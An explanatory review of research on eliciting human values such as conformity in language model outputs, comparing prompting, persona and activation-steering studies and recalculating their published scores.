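# Why some values are much harder to elicit in model behaviour than others

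## What does it mean to elicit a value from a language model?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to instructions. A value is a broad goal or principle, such as security or kindness to friends, that guides choices across many situations. Eliciting a value from a model means getting its output to express that value, through an instruction or some other intervention. Suppose a user writes that a friend has just lost her job, and a developer wants the model to answer "with achievement". The reply is easy to imagine. It would mention her skills, her next application and the better job she will get. If the developer instead wants an answer "with conformity", the model could advise the friend to do what people expect of someone out of work, which sounds odd, or it could be polite and avoid upsetting anyone, which looks like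 any other considerate reply.

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) ran an experiment similar to this example in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*. They had a chatbot continue everyday conversations, each time in line with one of ten named values. Conformity improved least, and they suggested that it may be too abstract, or too dependent on social context, to show up in a short reply. Testing that suggestion requires carefully defined terms, starting with the list of values.

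### Schwartz's ten values

The list comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Basic Human Values*, he derives ten values from three universal human needs: biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival of groups.

| Value | What a person who holds it wants | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Openness to change |
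| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
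| Conformity | To hold back from acts that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | To respect and keep the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order of the values around Schwartz's circle, so universalism, in the bottom row, is next to self-direction, in the top row, on the circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives. Achievement and power, for instance, both aim at social esteem. Values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing one's own success often gets in the way of helping others, and defying authority serves self-direction at the expense of conformity. Conformity and tradition share one wedge. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*,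 puts tradition on its outer edge because tradition clashes more strongly with the opposite values.

Schwartz distinguishes values by motive, which is hard to identify from text alone. In his account, benevolence and conformity both promote cooperative relations, but people cooperate out of benevolence because they inwardly want to, and out of conformity to avoid bad consequences. A short, considerate reply is consistent with either motive.

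The division into ten values is partly a matter of convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested the division on 15 samples from ten countries. They added face (keeping up one's public image) and humility, and split conformity into two values: compliance with rules, laws and formal obligations, and avoidance of upsetting or harming other people. A model might readily express one of these two and hardly express the other, which a study that uses only the broad value would miss.

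Four other lists appear in this research. Moral Foundations Theory sorts moral judgement into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. The philosopher W. D. Ross named seven duties, each binding unless a weightier one overrides it: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not harming others). The jurist Karel Vasak divided human rights into three generations, first civil and political rights, then economic, social and cultural rights, then collective rights such as peace and a healthy environment. The Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) are personality traits, which describe what a person is usually like, whereas values describe what the person aims at.

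### Ways to elicit a value

The simplest method is to name the value in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Abbo and Belpaeme used the command "Generate a short response that aligns with the value", followed by the value's name. For comparison, they ran a neutral prompt that asked only for a short response. When the prompt gives only the value's name, the model has to infer what a value such as conformity would look like in the conversation.

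A second method is to describe a person who holds the value and have the model answer as that person. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "Answer as a person that is", completed with a phrase from a values survey, such as "obeying all rules and laws" for the rule-following half of conformity. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) put a definition of the value into a similar sentence and varied the person described in four steps, from one who strongly values the thing defined to one who strongly rejects it. In another version, they replaced the description with a few short statements that a user had supposedly written or agreed with, and left the model to infer the user's values.

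Prompting a model with the name of a value, such as "conformity", differs from prompting it with a description, such as "obeying all rules and laws", because the description already specifies an action. If only the description elicits the value, the difficulty may come from the wording of the prompt.

Activation steering does without a verbal request. As a model generates text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect pairs of replies, one that strongly expresses the value and one that does not, and run both through the model. In the simplest version they average the activations for each set and subtract:

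v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations on replies that express the value, h⁻ for those on replies that do not, and v is the steering vector. While the model writes a new reply, researchers replace its activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv. The number α sets how strongly the model is steered toward the value, and a negative α steers it away. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses this method with one vector for each Schwartz value, built from replies to scenarios where values conflict. The quality of the pairs matters because if the replies meant to express conformity differ from the others mainly in being polite, the vector will encode politeness.

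### Ways to measure the result

Rozen and colleagues gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's values. It has 57 short portraits of imaginary people, three for each of the 19 narrower values. One describes someone who finds it important to take care of the people close to them. The model rates how similar it is to each person on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers then subtract the model's average rating from its score on each value, since a model that gives high ratings to everything would otherwise seem to hold every value strongly. The results are the model's description of itself, and a model that rates itself as rule-abiding may still write replies that show no sign of this.

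To score the replies themselves, researchers can use a value detector, a classifier trained to label a text as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a value. Abbo and Belpaeme used one and counted a value as present only where the detector found support, so both opposition and neutrality counted as absence. A detector can be wrong, and more often for some values than for others.

Detectors learn from texts that people have labelled with the values they express. In *ValueNet*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) gathered 21,374 short social scenarios and labelled whether each one supports, opposes or is unrelated to one of the ten Schwartz values. In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) had three crowdworkers check each of 9,324 arguments for 54 more specific values.

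An LLM judge is a language model that scores or ranks texts written by another. Kim and colleagues preferred ranking, because different judges gave the same text widely different scores. Their judge receives the reply and five reference texts of known strength, and orders all six from most supportive of the value to most opposed. It does this three times with different reference texts, and a statistical model converts the orderings into a score between −10 and 10. They fitted this scale separately for each value, so a 6 for conformity is not equivalent to a 6 for hedonism. This limits how literally one can read a ranking of values based on their scores.

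Human raters are the remaining option. They are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use them to check the automatic methods. Kim and colleagues had 25 people rate and rank samples of texts for this purpose.

### Three meanings of "hard to elicit"

A value can be hard to elicit because the model expresses it only weakly, even when instructed to express it.

Eliciting a value can also be hard because instructing the model to express it has little effect on its behaviour. Every model has a default level for each value, which is how strongly it expresses the value without being told to. Kim and colleagues subtract this default from the score under instruction and call the difference the steering gain. The size of this gain is the value's steerability.

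A model may also express more of a value on request but fail to express less of it, or the reverse. Abbo and Belpaeme never told their model to reject a value, so their experiment could not have revealed this pattern.

How far a value can rise also depends on its headroom, the distance between its default score and the top of the scale. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for four values, on a scale from −10 to 10.

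| Invented value | Default | Told to express it | Told to reject it | Change upwards | Change downwards | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | 8 | 9 | 1 | +1 | −7 | 2 |
| Daring | −2 | 4 | −7 | +6 | −5 | 12 |
| Thrift | 3 | 8 | 2.5 | +5 | −0.5 | 7 |
| Piety | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 7 |

Candour reaches the highest level of the four values, but instructing the model to express it adds only one point, so it is the easiest to elicit by level and nearly the hardest by upward change. Daring gains the most but reaches only 4. Thrift rises readily and hardly falls. Piety could rise seven points but rises only half a point, so a high default cannot explain why it barely changes.

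One way to allow for headroom is to divide the upward change by it. Candour and daring then come out equal, since each covers half the distance open to it, while piety covers about 7%. But dividing by a small headroom magnifies measurement errors. Candour has only two points of headroom, so an error of half a point in measuring its rise would change its result from a half to a quarter or three quarters. Kim and colleagues report a similar pattern in practice for security, which starts high and moves mostly downwards. They attribute this to limited headroom.

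### Abstract, relational and context-dependent values

Abbo and Belpaeme contrast "concrete or action-oriented" values with those of an "abstract or socially contextual nature". This contrast mixes at least three properties.

A value is abstract to the extent that its name leaves open which actions would express it. Schwartz regards all values as abstract goals, so the differences in abstractness are of degree. Hedonism is near the concrete end, since it has a single component, pleasure. Achievement is also fairly concrete, because a reply can express it by praising a success or setting a target. Universalism seems to belong at the abstract end, because it covers tolerance, justice for everyone and the protection of nature, which are quite different things to write about, though Abbo and Belpaeme count it among the more concrete values. Conformity is the most disputable case. The word alone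 does not specify a rule to follow, but Schwartz describes conformity as deference to actual people, such as parents, teachers and bosses, and tradition as deference to customs and ideas. Schwartz and colleagues also refer to the "greater abstractness of tradition values". If abstractness explains conformity's poor response, tradition should respond even less.

A relational value is one that a person can show only towards another person or a group. Benevolence and the interpersonal half of conformity clearly qualify, but hedonism does not, since a person can enjoy a meal alone. Schwartz similarly separates values that mainly regulate personal interests from those that mainly regulate relations with others, but he classifies some values differently. He counts power as personal, although dominance requires other people, and tradition as social, although a believer can keep a fast in private.

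A value is context-dependent if the appropriate way to express it changes with the situation, or if some situations give no chance to express it. In Schwartz's account, values influence action when they are relevant in the context and important to the person. Conformity is highly context-dependent because it responds to current expectations, which may change, whereas tradition responds to expectations set in the past. Tradition is still hard to rate because its demands are steady within one culture but differ greatly between cultures, and a model often has no information about the user's culture. Security can be expressed only where there is some threat or uncertainty, and a request for a pancake recipe involves neither. Benevolence can be expressed in nearly any conversation, though what counts as help varies.

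Conformity is relational, context-dependent and, on some readings, abstract, so its poor response to instruction cannot by itself show which property is responsible. Comparing it with neighbouring values is more useful. Benevolence is just as relational but depends much less on the situation. If benevolence responds well to instruction and conformity does not, being relational is probably not the obstacle, as long as both values start with similar room to increase.

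## Which values respond least when a model is simply told to express them?

In Abbo and Belpaeme's experiment, naming a value in the prompt increased the expression of all ten Schwartz values. Conformity improved least and still appeared in barely half of the results. Abbo and Belpaeme published the counts behind their scores, so readers can recalculate how far conformity stands apart from the other nine values and check the pair's suggested explanation.

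### The experiment

The experiment used conversations from *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation* (Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021). Each crowdworker received a short description of an everyday event and wrote both sides of a conversation about it between two friends, in four to six turns. In one dialogue, Tracy tells a friend about an unexpected raise, and the friend replies that it feels good to be rewarded for hard work. In another, Addison plans a group holiday in Mexico and a friend suggests scuba diving. Abbo and Belpaeme took 1,000 of these dialogues and had a model write the next turn of each.

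The model was QuixiAI's *Wizard Vicuna 13B Uncensored*, an open model from 2023 with 13 billion parameters. Its developer left out training responses containing "alignment / moralizing" so that others could add their own alignment later. Abbo and Belpaeme wanted an uncensored model because an ordinary chatbot's guardrails might have interfered with their instruction. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero to make the results easier to repeat.

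The neutral prompt asked only for a short response. The value prompt also named the value in its final command, after an opening line telling the model that its responses "are based on a specific value". It did not define the value or give an example. The model answered each dialogue ten times under this prompt, once for each value.

A value detector then looked for the value before and after the model's turn. For the "before" reading it took the last two turns of the dialogue. For the "after" reading it took the last turn together with the model's reply, so that it had some context. For each value, every dialogue has one of four outcomes:

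- **Gained (G):** the value was absent before and present after.
- **Retained (R):** the value was present both times.
- **Lost (L):** the value was present before and absent after.
- **Neutral (N):** the value was absent both times.

The "after" reading includes a turn that the model did not write, so a value in that turn can count as present even if the model's reply doesn't express it. The percentages below therefore somewhat overstate how often the replies express a value. That turn is the same under both prompts, so any difference between the prompts comes from the replies.

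### From four counts to one score

Abbo and Belpaeme combine the counts into a score for each value:

S = G + R − L − 0.5N

Gaining a value and keeping it are equally good outcomes, so both have a weight of 1. Losing a value that the prompt explicitly requested has a weight of −1. A neutral outcome gets half the penalty, −0.5, because some values do not apply to some conversations, especially when the text is short.

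The best possible score is always 1,000, but the worst depends on how many dialogues showed the value at the start. They therefore rescale each score to run from 0 to 1:

Ŝ = (S − S_min) / (1000 − S_min)

In the conformity row, for example, the detector found the value in 249 of the 1,000 dialogues before the model replied and did not find it in the other 751. In the worst case, the model would lose conformity in all 249 and gain it in none of the others, so S_min = −249 − 0.5 × 751 = −624.5.

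| Conformity | Gained | Retained | Lost | Neutral | S | Ŝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 232 | 180 | 69 | 519 | 232 + 180 − 69 − 259.5 = 83.5 | 708 / 1624.5 = 0.44 |
| Value prompt | 313 | 201 | 48 | 438 | 313 + 201 − 48 − 219 = 247 | 871.5 / 1624.5 = 0.54 |

Conformity thus improved by 0.10. The average over all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83, so the instruction worked well in general.

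The weights look arbitrary, and a reader might suspect that a different choice would rescue conformity. It would not. Every dialogue that began with the value ends up as either retained or lost, and every other dialogue as either gained or neutral. Substituting these totals into the formula reduces the rescaled score to

Ŝ = (1.5G + 2R) / (1.5A + 2P)

where P is the number of dialogues that showed the value at the start and A the number that did not. This is simply the share of dialogues that show the value at the end, except that a dialogue which already had the value counts a third more than one which did not. The plain share, (G + R) / 1000, puts the ten values in the same order of improvement and is easier to interpret.

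### Conformity against the other nine values

The table below lists the values by how much of the possible increase the instruction produced. Conformity, for example, was present in 41.2% of cases under the neutral prompt, so it could rise by at most 58.8 points. The instruction raised it by 10.2 points, or 17% of the possible increase. The percentages are calculated from the published counts, while the score gains are Abbo and Belpaeme's own figures.

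| Value | Present, neutral prompt | Present, value prompt | Gain in score | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 41% | 51% | 0.10 | 17% |
| Stimulation | 66% | 81% | 0.14 | 44% |
| Benevolence | 58% | 78% | 0.19 | 48% |
| Tradition | 51% | 81% | 0.29 | 61% |
| Power | 62% | 86% | 0.22 | 63% |
| Universalism | 79% | 93% | 0.12 | 64% |
| Hedonism | 47% | 85% | 0.36 | 71% |
| Security | 53% | 88% | 0.33 | 74% |
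| Self-direction | 37% | 84% | 0.46 | 75% |
| Achievement | 54% | 93% | 0.37 | 84% |

Conformity is an outlier in both the level it reached and the share of headroom closed. The value prompt brought it to 51%, while the next-lowest value, benevolence, reached 78%. The prompt closed 17% of the headroom for conformity, compared with 44% for stimulation, the next lowest.

The gap is much smaller when measured only by gain in score, with conformity at 0.10 and universalism at 0.12. On a rough calculation, sampling error could move conformity's ten-point rise by about four points in either direction, so the order of these two values could be due to chance. But universalism had little room to rise because it was already present in 79% of cases under the neutral prompt, while conformity rose little despite having plenty of room.

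Self-direction is the best comparison for conformity because the two were about equally common under the neutral prompt, at 37% and 41% of cases respectively. The instruction raised self-direction to 84% but conformity only to 51%. Their default levels and room to increase were too similar to explain a difference that large.

The rarity of conformity in the original dialogues also cannot explain why it responded less to prompting. It was the least common value there, at 25%, but tradition (30%), self-direction (31%) and security (32%) were not much more common, and all three rose by at least 30 points when the prompt named them.

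The four outcome counts also show that the model added conformity in only 42% of the dialogues that did not already show it, compared with 64% (stimulation) to 89% (achievement) for the other nine values. Of the 249 dialogues that already showed conformity, the model dropped it in 48 (19%) after the value prompt, compared with 2% to 6% for the other values. A lack of suitable openings would explain why the model adds conformity less often. It explains less well why the model drops it more often because, if the detector read those 249 dialogues correctly, the conversation had just given an opening for conformity.

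A neutral reply increased conformity more than the instruction did. The presence of conformity rose from 25% in the original dialogues to 41% after a neutral reply, and telling the model to express it added only ten more points. For self-direction, the neutral reply added six points and the instruction added 47. The detector may often count normal considerate conversation as conformity, and the model, when told to conform, may add little to what it would have written anyway.

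### The concrete-versus-abstract explanation

Abbo and Belpaeme name universalism, achievement and security as values that benefited more than others from the value prompt. They suggest that the difference between concrete values and abstract or socially contextual ones may explain this, but they do not test that explanation. They did not rate the ten values for concreteness or vary how concretely the prompt described a value.

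Their table gives the explanation mixed support at best. Universalism is a poor example of a value that benefited, since its score gain was the second smallest of the ten and its headroom figure is in the middle of the range. The three values they name have the highest final scores, and universalism is among them largely because it started high. The three values that gained most are self-direction, achievement and hedonism.

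Self-direction gained the most even though it seems fairly abstract, which is a problem for the explanation. Its name suggests that people should decide for themselves, but not what they should decide. One could reasonably reply that the value is concrete, since Schwartz defines it partly through verbs, "choosing, creating, exploring", and advising a friend to do what feels right is enough to express it. But it is easy to reclassify a value as concrete after seeing that it responded well. Without a rating of concreteness made in advance, almost any result can fit the explanation.

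Schwartz's theory offers two comparisons that do not depend on the results. Tradition is more abstract than conformity, since it involves deference to customs and ideas instead of to actual people, yet it rose from 51% to 81% and closed 61% of its headroom. The other comparison favours the explanation. Achievement, which Schwartz associates with successful performance "in concrete interaction", closed 84% of its headroom, against 63% for power, which he associates with a dominant position in the wider social system. Still, power responded far better than conformity, so any effect of concreteness on achievement and power is small compared with the gap that needs explaining.

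Breadth is another possible stand-in for abstractness, since a value that covers many different things gives less guidance on what to write. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, lists the items that represent each broad value in his survey. Universalism has eight, from social justice to a world of beauty. Conformity has four (politeness, obedience, self-discipline, and honouring parents and elders), and stimulation and hedonism have three each. The instruction closed 64% of the headroom for universalism, the broadest value, and 44% for stimulation, one of the narrowest, so breadth does not predict the results either. Conformity's items are also not especially abstract, since most people could say what a polite or obedient act looks like.

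The other half of the suggestion, that conformity is "socially contextual", fits the results somewhat better. Conformity and benevolence both require another person, and they have the lowest and third-lowest shares of headroom closed. But stimulation, which a person can pursue alone, falls between them, and benevolence's share is nearly three times conformity's. Being relational may make a value somewhat harder to elicit, but it cannot explain most of conformity's deficit. The experiment cannot test context-dependence separately, because all 1,000 dialogues are between friends chatting about everyday events.

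A narrower version of the "action-oriented" idea fits the results better. Schwartz defines most of the ten values in terms of something to pursue, enjoy, protect or respect, but he defines conformity in terms of restraint. Praising a friend's hard work when she shares good news visibly expresses achievement. Holding back a tactless remark expresses conformity, but the reply doesn't show that anything was held back.

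Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this using a different method in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They fine-tuned (further trained) three open models on a small set of examples to give low ratings to survey statements expressing one chosen value. The models then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. If the training carried over, the models' verdicts should shift towards those of someone who cares less about that value. Of the seven values with enough posts for a proper test, six showed the expected shift in at least two of the three models. For conformity, the verdicts moved slightly the opposite way in all three, by 2.4 to 3.6 points on the paper's measure, even though the training had changed the models' survey answers about it.

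Nie and colleagues also report that training statements about actions carried over more reliably than statements about restraint, deference or maintaining a state. Of these three, restraint seems the most relevant to why conformity responded poorly to prompting, because tradition involves deference and security involves maintaining a state, yet both responded well when Abbo and Belpaeme's prompt named them. However, Nie and colleagues reduced a value through training and measured moral verdicts, whereas Abbo and Belpaeme tried to increase it through a prompt and measured conversation. Their agreement on conformity suggests a common cause, but the causes could differ.

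### How much one model and a bare name can show

The headroom figures assume that every value could appear in every dialogue. That may be false, especially for conformity. Suppose conformity could sensibly appear in only 60% of these conversations. The instruction could then have added at most 19 points instead of 59, and the ten points it did add would be 54% of the possible gain, which would no longer stand out. Nobody has measured the true ceiling for each value in these dialogues. The detector also adds uncertainty, since its accuracy on labelled test sentences ranged from 51% for security to 82% for conformity.

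The experiment also lacks a useful control, because the detector checked each reply only for the value named in the prompt. The results therefore don't show whether naming tradition would have raised conformity as much as naming conformity did. Part of every gain could come from a general effect, such as the model writing more opinionated replies whenever a prompt mentions values. If so, the specific effect of the word "conformity" could be even smaller than ten points.

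The model was weak by current standards. QuixiAI lists scores of 48% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing yields 25%, and 9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model this weak might fail to work out what conformity would mean in a chat about a holiday. But it handled universalism, which is an uncommon word, so general weakness does not fully explain the failure. Removing moralising responses from the training data may have affected conformity in particular, because such a filter would tend to remove advice to respect rules and other people's expectations. This is speculation, and settling it would require an experiment on the unfiltered version of the model.

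Giving the model only the value's name is probably the more serious limitation. In ordinary English, "conformity" suggests going along with the crowd, so a model could reasonably take the instruction to mean agreeing with whatever the friend has just said. Schwartz does not mean that kind of agreement, and a detector trained on his definitions might not count it. Describing the value in the prompt makes such misreadings less likely. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, then added that such a person values status, prestige and control over people and resources.

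Conformity can respond fully when the prompt defines it and the models are stronger. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) moved it from fifth to first among the ten values on GPT-5.2, and from seventh to first on Qwen3-Max. However, their models, prompt wording and task (dilemmas in which two values conflict) all differed from Abbo and Belpaeme's, and any of the three could explain the different result.

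## Does the pattern hold across more models and other lists of values?

In a larger study, Kim and colleagues tested ten models on 32 values and again found that conformity barely responded to instruction. Their models expressed conformity fairly strongly even when the prompt told them to reject it, whereas in Abbo and Belpaeme's dialogues it was still missing from about half of the results after the prompt asked for it. In one questionnaire study, however, conformity rose and fell readily.

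### Ten models and 32 values

The 32 values come from four lists. Kim and colleagues took Schwartz's ten values and added face and humility from his later version of the list. The other 20 are the six moral foundations, Ross's seven duties and seven groups of human rights, such as political, economic and cultural rights.

The models answered 500 questions, 100 from each of five existing collections of questionnaire items, opinion-poll questions and moral dilemmas. To get a varied sample, the researchers sorted each collection into clusters of similar questions and picked from the centre of each cluster. In one question, the model can donate a large sum to charity, but only by giving up a luxury it has been saving for. The example prompts limit each answer to 100 words.

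Each model first answered with no value mentioned, then as a person who strongly or slightly values or rejects a particular value. The prompt gave the value's definition but not its name. For benevolence, it referred to the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent personal contact.

In the version with statements supposedly made by a user, each prompt contained three short texts. For benevolence, these ranged from not helping an old lady to rescuing people from concentration camps.

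The scores from −10 to 10 are based on the judgments of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Gemma 3 was also one of the ten models tested, so it ranked its own replies as well as those of the other nine.

### Which values moved

Across the ten models, prompting for more or less of a value hardly moved conformity and "several morality items" from their default scores. Prompting for more raised the scores for hedonism and most of the rights, but prompting for less lowered them only a little. Many of Schwartz's other values and many of Ross's duties moved substantially in both directions, while security moved mostly downwards.

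The concrete-versus-abstract explanation does not fit hedonism well. Hedonism is probably the most concrete of Schwartz's values, so a model should know how to reject it just as well as it knows how to express it. Many rights are fairly concrete too, since most people can say what it means to have a right to vote or to a fair trial. If abstractness were the only obstacle, reducing a model's expression of these values would be as easy as increasing it.

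The duties help test whether relational values are harder to elicit. Fidelity, gratitude and reparation are relational because each requires someone else to whom a promise, thanks or compensation is owed. Kim and colleagues report large movements for many of the seven duties, though not necessarily all. This suggests that a relational value can still respond well to elicitation.

The results would be more informative if the discussion named the moral items that did not shift. Authority is the obvious one to check, because the researchers' map of how values relate places it close to conformity. If authority did not shift while care did, deference might be hard to steer regardless of which list of values is used.

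### Which models moved

Kim and colleagues sort the models into three groups:

| How far the models moved | Models |
|---|---|
| Little, especially downwards | Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Clearly upwards, moderately downwards | Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss, Mistral 3.1 |
| Far in both directions | Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 |

The groups differed most on benevolence and universalism. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed near their default scores on these two values even when told to strongly reject them, while Grok 4 and the other models in the last group fell far below their defaults.

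The published replies to the charity question show that models can resist a prompt for different reasons. Each model was told to be a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the prompt, keeping the money and dismissing other people's problems. Claude 4 Sonnet declined to play the part, and Phi-4 suggested splitting the money between the charity and the luxury. Qwen3 donated, with the confused reasoning that donating would go against the interests of the people it cared about. Refusing, compromising and misunderstanding the prompt could all leave the score close to its default.

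When the prompt used texts attributed to the user instead of a definition, the models kept the values in the same order, but the largest movements shrank. Values that had hardly moved with the definition now moved slightly, so examples may help a little with the hardest values.

Model size may explain some of the differences. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of changing how eight models from three families rank values: direct instruction, scoring rubrics, worked examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas. Large models' rankings shifted much more than small models' did, and scenarios had the strongest effect.

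The open models in Kim and colleagues' test fit this loosely. Phi-4, the smallest at 14 billion parameters, moved least, while Gemma 3 (27 billion) and GLM-4 (32 billion) moved far. But Qwen3, also at 32 billion, moved only moderately, so size is at most part of the explanation.

Tang and colleagues' result also suggests that Abbo and Belpaeme may have underestimated the effect of prompting, since they used a 13-billion-parameter model and a plain instruction. But it does not show that a larger model would express more conformity, because a model's ranking of values can change a great deal while one value stays at the same rank.

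### Conformity was hard to lower

The clearest numbers for conformity come from a smaller test in which Kim and colleagues steered four values on questions from ValueNet, the collection of labelled social scenarios. They report the average scores but not which models the averages cover. The last column shows differences calculated from those scores.

| Value | Prompt says to reject it | Prompt says to value it | Difference |
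|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 4.7 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Face | 5.1 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Humility | 2.5 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Benevolence | −3.3 | 6.5 | 9.8 |

Each value has its own scale, so comparisons between values are rough. When the prompt asked for a value, all four ended with similar scores, between 6.5 and 7.6. When the prompt asked models to reject a value, conformity stood out because its score stayed at 4.7, while benevolence fell below zero. Benevolence involves other people at least as much as conformity does, so the need for another person cannot explain this difference.

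Zero on each scale is the average for a large pool of reference texts, in which texts for and against the value are roughly balanced. A score of 4.7 for conformity therefore puts the replies well above the average text. It does not prove that they openly supported conformity, because a polite reply might score that high without recommending that anyone follow a rule.

The small rise in the conformity score is weak evidence that conformity is hard to elicit, because the score may have had little room to rise. If the default score lay between 4.7 and 7.1, it could have risen by only about three to five points, and perhaps less in practice, since none of the four values averaged above 7.6. It could have fallen by about 15 to 17 points, so the small fall is much stronger evidence that conformity is hard to suppress.

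Face moved about as little as conformity, although the researchers do not list it among the hard values. Both values depend on what other people expect or think, and a short question may give little information about that. This fits the idea that context-dependent values are harder to steer, but four values are too few to test it properly, especially since the researchers chose them for another purpose.

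Some prompts also lowered conformity. When the prompt described a person with five values, a strong demand for universalism could lower conformity even if the prompt also asked for slightly more of it. Conformity's score also fell to −1.7 when the prompt targeted its two parts, rules and interpersonal conformity, so its high score when the prompt rejects it depends partly on how the prompt describes the value.

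### Why the two studies disagree about the level

The two studies agree only that instructing a model to express conformity makes it express little more of it. In Abbo and Belpaeme's test, the level of conformity was low and changed little. In Kim and colleagues' test, it also changed little, but its level was not low. Their result is clearest for downward changes.

Many differences between the studies could explain this. Abbo and Belpaeme gave one older model the value's name in casual conversations between friends. Kim and colleagues gave newer models a definition and asked them questions about choices and opinions, which offer more chances to mention rules and other people's expectations.

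The scoring methods could also give similar replies opposite results. If a model replies considerately but mentions no rule or expectation, Abbo and Belpaeme's detector might label the reply neutral towards conformity, which counts as absence. A judge that ranks the same reply against texts about rude or disobedient acts might place it near the top. Scoring one set of replies with both methods would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

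The studies are not fully independent, because both rely on ValueNet. Abbo and Belpaeme's detector was trained on ValueNet's labelled scenarios, and Kim and colleagues included those scenarios among their reference texts for Schwartz's values. If ValueNet's labels for conformity are peculiar, both measurements could be affected. Their agreement that conformity responds poorly is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

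### Questionnaires give mixed results

Naming a value seemed to have little useful effect on questionnaire answers in a 2024 study. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) gave models such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Yi, Command R and GPT-4o a 21-item questionnaire that describes people who hold different values, such as someone who likes to think up new ideas. For each description, the model chose between "This person is like me" and "This person is not like me".

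The researchers then added an instruction to answer according to a named value. They measured its influence as

influence of v = p(c | v) − p(c | no value)

Here v is the named value, c is the answer the model prefers when the prompt names v, and p is the probability that the model gives that answer. Unrelated values usually had more influence on an item than the relevant one. If the models understood the names in Schwartz's sense, "self-direction", for example, should have had the most influence on the item about new ideas. Moore and colleagues concluded that these models could not be steered to Schwartz's values in this way.

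That conclusion may be too strong, because the measure depends on how much room a probability has to rise. Suppose a model already gives "like me" a probability of 0.9 for the person with new ideas. Naming self-direction can then add at most 0.1. Naming conformity might sensibly raise the probability of "not like me" from 0.1 to 0.8. Conformity would then have at least seven times as much measured influence, even though the model responded correctly to both names.

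The result is also a general failure across the values, not one specific to conformity. In Abbo and Belpaeme's dialogues, by contrast, naming a value worked well for most values.

Prompting a model with a personality seems to work better than giving it a questionnaire alone. Rozen and colleagues found that, without such a prompt, a model either gave nearly identical answers each time or contradicted itself on questions about the same value. Personality prompts made its answers about each value more consistent, to varying degrees.

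Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, tested this approach on all ten values. They described each value to GPT-4o-mini with three trait words, such as freedom, creativity and independence for self-direction. They used words with opposite meanings to describe a person who rejects the value. The model completed the 57-item questionnaire 300 times as each of these people and 300 times as "a neutral individual".

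Every value, including both halves of conformity, scored above its neutral result when the prompt affirmed the value and below that result when the prompt rejected it. The upward shifts had t-values of 31 for interpersonal conformity and 44 for rules, and the t-values for all the scales ranged from 20 to 155. A t-value divides a shift by the uncertainty in measuring it, so a small but very consistent shift can have a high t-value. These results therefore show that conformity moved, but they can't be used to rank the values by how far they moved.

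The conformity persona produced a profile close to those of the security and tradition personas, and to those of the personas that rejected stimulation and self-direction. Schwartz's circle of values predicts this similarity, but it also means that a prompt for conformity may produce generally cautious, traditional answers, with a higher conformity score being only one part of the change.

Answering the questionnaire was also easier than writing a reply. The trait words came mainly from Schwartz's descriptions of the values, so the model could often match them to similar wording in the items. In a conversation, it would have to work out what a person with those traits would say.

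The questionnaire's format also mattered. When Hyland and colleagues presented all the items together, 16 of the 19 narrower values passed a standard check of whether answers about the same value vary together. When they presented each item separately, none passed. The example prompt from Moore and colleagues contains a single item, so the lack of surrounding questions may have contributed to their negative result. However, a model that sees all the items can copy its earlier answers, which makes it look more consistent.

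### Values that are hard in more than one study

Different values rank lowest in a study from November 2026. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* tests whether a model's advice reflects the priorities of 152 real people who completed a values questionnaire. For each scenario, the prompt names up to two relevant values that matter to the person and up to two that matter less. A rank correlation measures how well the values in the reply match the person's priorities, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

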